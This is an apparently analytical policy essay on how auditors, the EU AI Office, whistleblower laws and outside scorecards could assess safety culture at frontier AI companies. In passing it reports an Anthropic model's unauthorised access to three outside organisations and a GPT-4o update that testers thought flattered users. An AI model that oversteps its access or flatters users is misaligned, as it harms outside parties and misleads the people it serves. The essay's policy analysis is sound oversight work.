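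The proposal is less convincing where it classes culture as slow-moving and suggests a deep assessment once or twice a year. That schedule may suit a nuclear plant, but at an AI company a reorganisation or a few dismissals could within a week change what staff are willing to say. The proposal does provide for extra reviews after major events, and a standard could count dismissals of safety staff among those events.

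The other is that it refers auditors to the scale that runs from "pathological" to "generative" cultures, which produced flattering answers in the Dutch helicopter squadron. But Brundage and colleagues mainly want auditors to find out whether a company looks for hidden faults, and records can help show this.

In January 2026 they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier AI company's safety culture. Evaluators focused on models, and the embedded evaluators who arrived later in the year have mostly focused on them too.

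### The European measure on risk culture

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

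Measure 8.3, on culture, commits companies that sign the code to "promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures" so that the people who manage systemic risks "take a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". It gives seven examples of indicators, and an auditor could look for evidence of each, though any of that evidence could be misleading.

| Indicator in the code | Evidence an auditor could request | How the evidence could mislead |
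|---|---|---|
| "setting the tone for a healthy systemic risk culture from the top" | Leaders' messages to staff about the safety framework | Leaders can praise a framework and still overrule it |
| "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk" | Objections to past releases, and the replies | A lack of objections may mean agreement or fear |
| "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk | Bonus criteria and reporting lines | Staff may still answer informally to a former manager, as some did at Boeing |
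| "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels and understand the framework | The questions, response rate and results by team | Staff know which answers look good |
| "internal reporting channels are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately" | Each report, with dates and outcome | Staff may take their concerns elsewhere |
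| "annually informing workers of the Signatory's whistleblower protection policy" | The yearly notice | Staff can receive a notice without trusting it |
| "not retaliating in any form" against people who publish information on systemic risks or give it to the authorities | Dismissals, demotions and poor appraisals that followed a disclosure | The company may give another reason |

These are examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory doesn't have to survey its staff. The code is more definite about who holds responsibility. Under Measure 8.1, a company that assigns its risk roles in a specified way can presume it has complied. Measure 8.3 has no such presumption, which leaves room for judgement but makes a breach hard to prove.

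The wording on surveys also encourages companies to ask easy questions, because it treats a survey that finds staff comfortable as the indicator of a healthy culture. A company that asks searching questions and gets worrying answers looks less healthy. It would be better to credit companies for publishing their questions and showing what they changed after a bad result.

The protection from retaliation may not extend to staff who talk to outside evaluators. It covers "publishing" and giving information to "competent authorities", but a private conversation with an evaluator is hardly publishing, and METR is not a competent authority. Even if Korbak is right about why OpenAI dismissed him, the company could argue that the indicator doesn't apply. Staff may have other protection under the EU's separate whistleblower directive, which Samwald and colleagues do not change.

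Two other measures may reveal more about informal practice, although neither mentions culture. Signatories must assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own framework, including "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". In effect, they must list where their actual work differed from the written framework. They must also keep track of key decisions about systemic risk so they can show the EU's AI Office, on request, that they have followed the code.

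### What the AI Office has requested

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office also launched a whistleblower tool, which gives it a source of information that companies don't control.

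The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in response to two incidents that summer, the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

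No public account of the requests mentions risk culture or staff surveys. The AI Office may still have asked about them, because the full questions are not public and Virkkunen gave only examples.

The European Commission's guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), also offers companies preparing for enforcement more help with allocating responsibility than with safety culture. It interprets all three measures on responsibility and recommends priorities for each, but it focuses on 8.1, where "the need for clarification is greatest", and provides a detailed checklist only for that measure.

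### Whistleblower law in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of the employees who could describe a company's safety culture, though it doesn't require anyone to assess that culture. The protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of frontier models may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the Act or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors.

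The protection applies to reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Like the European indicator, it leaves out private evaluators. It would also have done little to protect the testers who thought the GPT-4o update flattered users, because flattery falls far short of the law's definition of catastrophe.

The law is more useful when a company breaks one of its own published rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company promises in its framework that two reviewers will read the test results before a release, and they don't, an employee who reports this is reporting a violation of the Act. Skipping the same step may not break any law if it is only a custom.

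New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, contains no whistleblower protection. Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects those who report what they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public.

A proposed federal law, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, but in early December 2026 it was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the summer of 2028.

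Such a law would give evaluators a right of entry that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. But the Boeing review showed that a legal mandate alone doesn't keep a company from influencing the interviews. To learn about informal practice, government evaluators would need the right to choose whom they interview, and employees would need protection for what they say in interviews as well as for formal complaints.

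### What outsiders can score from documents

Several groups grade companies from the outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies, and eight received 10% or less on risk culture. Anthropic received 50% because it commits to regular training in information security.

Such scores depend heavily on what a company chooses to write. xAI received 50% on leadership's commitment to managing risk, the same as Anthropic, for a framework that says xAI "seriously considers safety and security". Seven months later, a panel that looked at a wider range of evidence found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

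That panel graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

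Sixteen of the 34 questions concern whistleblowing policies. Two of the four indicators for governance and accountability cover how openly a company publishes its whistleblowing policy and how good the policy is. A third covers the company's reporting culture and its record with whistleblowers, and comes closest to informal practice. The fourth covers the company's structure and mandate. Across the four indicators together, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus and Meta a D-plus.

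The panel thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but found that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. Outsiders could detect this gap between policy and practice because the dispute had become public. Assessors using the same method would find no problem at a company whose staff were too frightened to speak.

The Future of Life Institute itself calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its seven reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and it publishes only their average grades, so readers can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or some gave a B and others a D. The June cut-off also means that OpenAI's grade predates both the break-in at Hugging Face and the dismissal of the three researchers.

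The companies that answered the questionnaire averaged 1.83 out of 4.3 overall, compared with 0.58 for those that didn't. But answering is one of the 37 indicators, and companies with better practices have more reason to answer, so the difference doesn't show that the answers revealed anything new.

### Whether a standard would produce only paperwork

Critics of auditing worry that once a standard mentions culture, companies will produce documents about culture. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued more generally in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the activity itself, and that their reports give reassurance that the evidence may not justify.

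Research on workplace safety gives this some support. *Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examined the corrective actions that followed safety audits and found that most tidied up documents or dealt with minor matters, while few addressed a serious hazard. Davis-Besse's own auditors likewise relied on a written report and missed the acid on the reactor head.

The study is weaker evidence than it first appears. An auditor may have found few serious hazards because the site had few, and correcting a document sometimes removes a danger, for example if the instructions for isolating a machine were wrong. To settle the question, researchers would need to know which hazards were present, for example by planting them. A company could take 30 release files, alter a few so that the signature comes before the results, and count how many of the altered files auditors notice.

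Financial auditing has a longer record, and Brundage and colleagues report that American inspectors who check auditors' work have repeatedly criticised a box-checking approach that can miss systemic problems. Auditors' fees can also weaken their scrutiny. Enron paid its auditor about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit, so a harsh opinion would have put both fees at risk. AI companies would probably pay their auditors too, and Brundage and colleagues want research into alternatives, such as payment by insurers.

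They also expect companies to work towards whatever an auditor measures. The European indicator on reporting channels shows how this could happen. Suppose one company receives 40 internal reports in a year and resolves 30, while another receives 10 and resolves 9. The second has the better rate, 90% against 75%, but perhaps only because it discouraged difficult reports. An auditor would have to read the reports to find out.

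However, a standard that ignored informal practice would leave it to people who benefit from keeping it vague. Nobody can hold a company to a custom it has never acknowledged, and staff who followed the custom have no protection if a manager later disowns it. Accident investigators also need records, and Samwald and colleagues warn that information about the lead-up to an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices the incident.

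Boeing's internal surveys also show that paperwork can reveal a serious problem. Brundage and colleagues report that 39% of the employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. But these findings could help only if someone with authority acted on them.

Even a company that keeps honest records has a reason to write less down. Under SB 53, staff can report the company for breaking any specific promise in its framework, so a cautious lawyer may advise making fewer promises. A legislature could reduce this effect by setting a minimum that every company must include.

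The minimum could cover events and leave out attitudes. For each release, a company would record every safety objection, the evidence behind it, who answered it and when, and whether the release changed. Staff could still fill in the record carelessly or keep their objections to themselves. But an auditor could check the record against the messages staff sent that week, which isn't possible with a statement that the company has a healthy risk culture.
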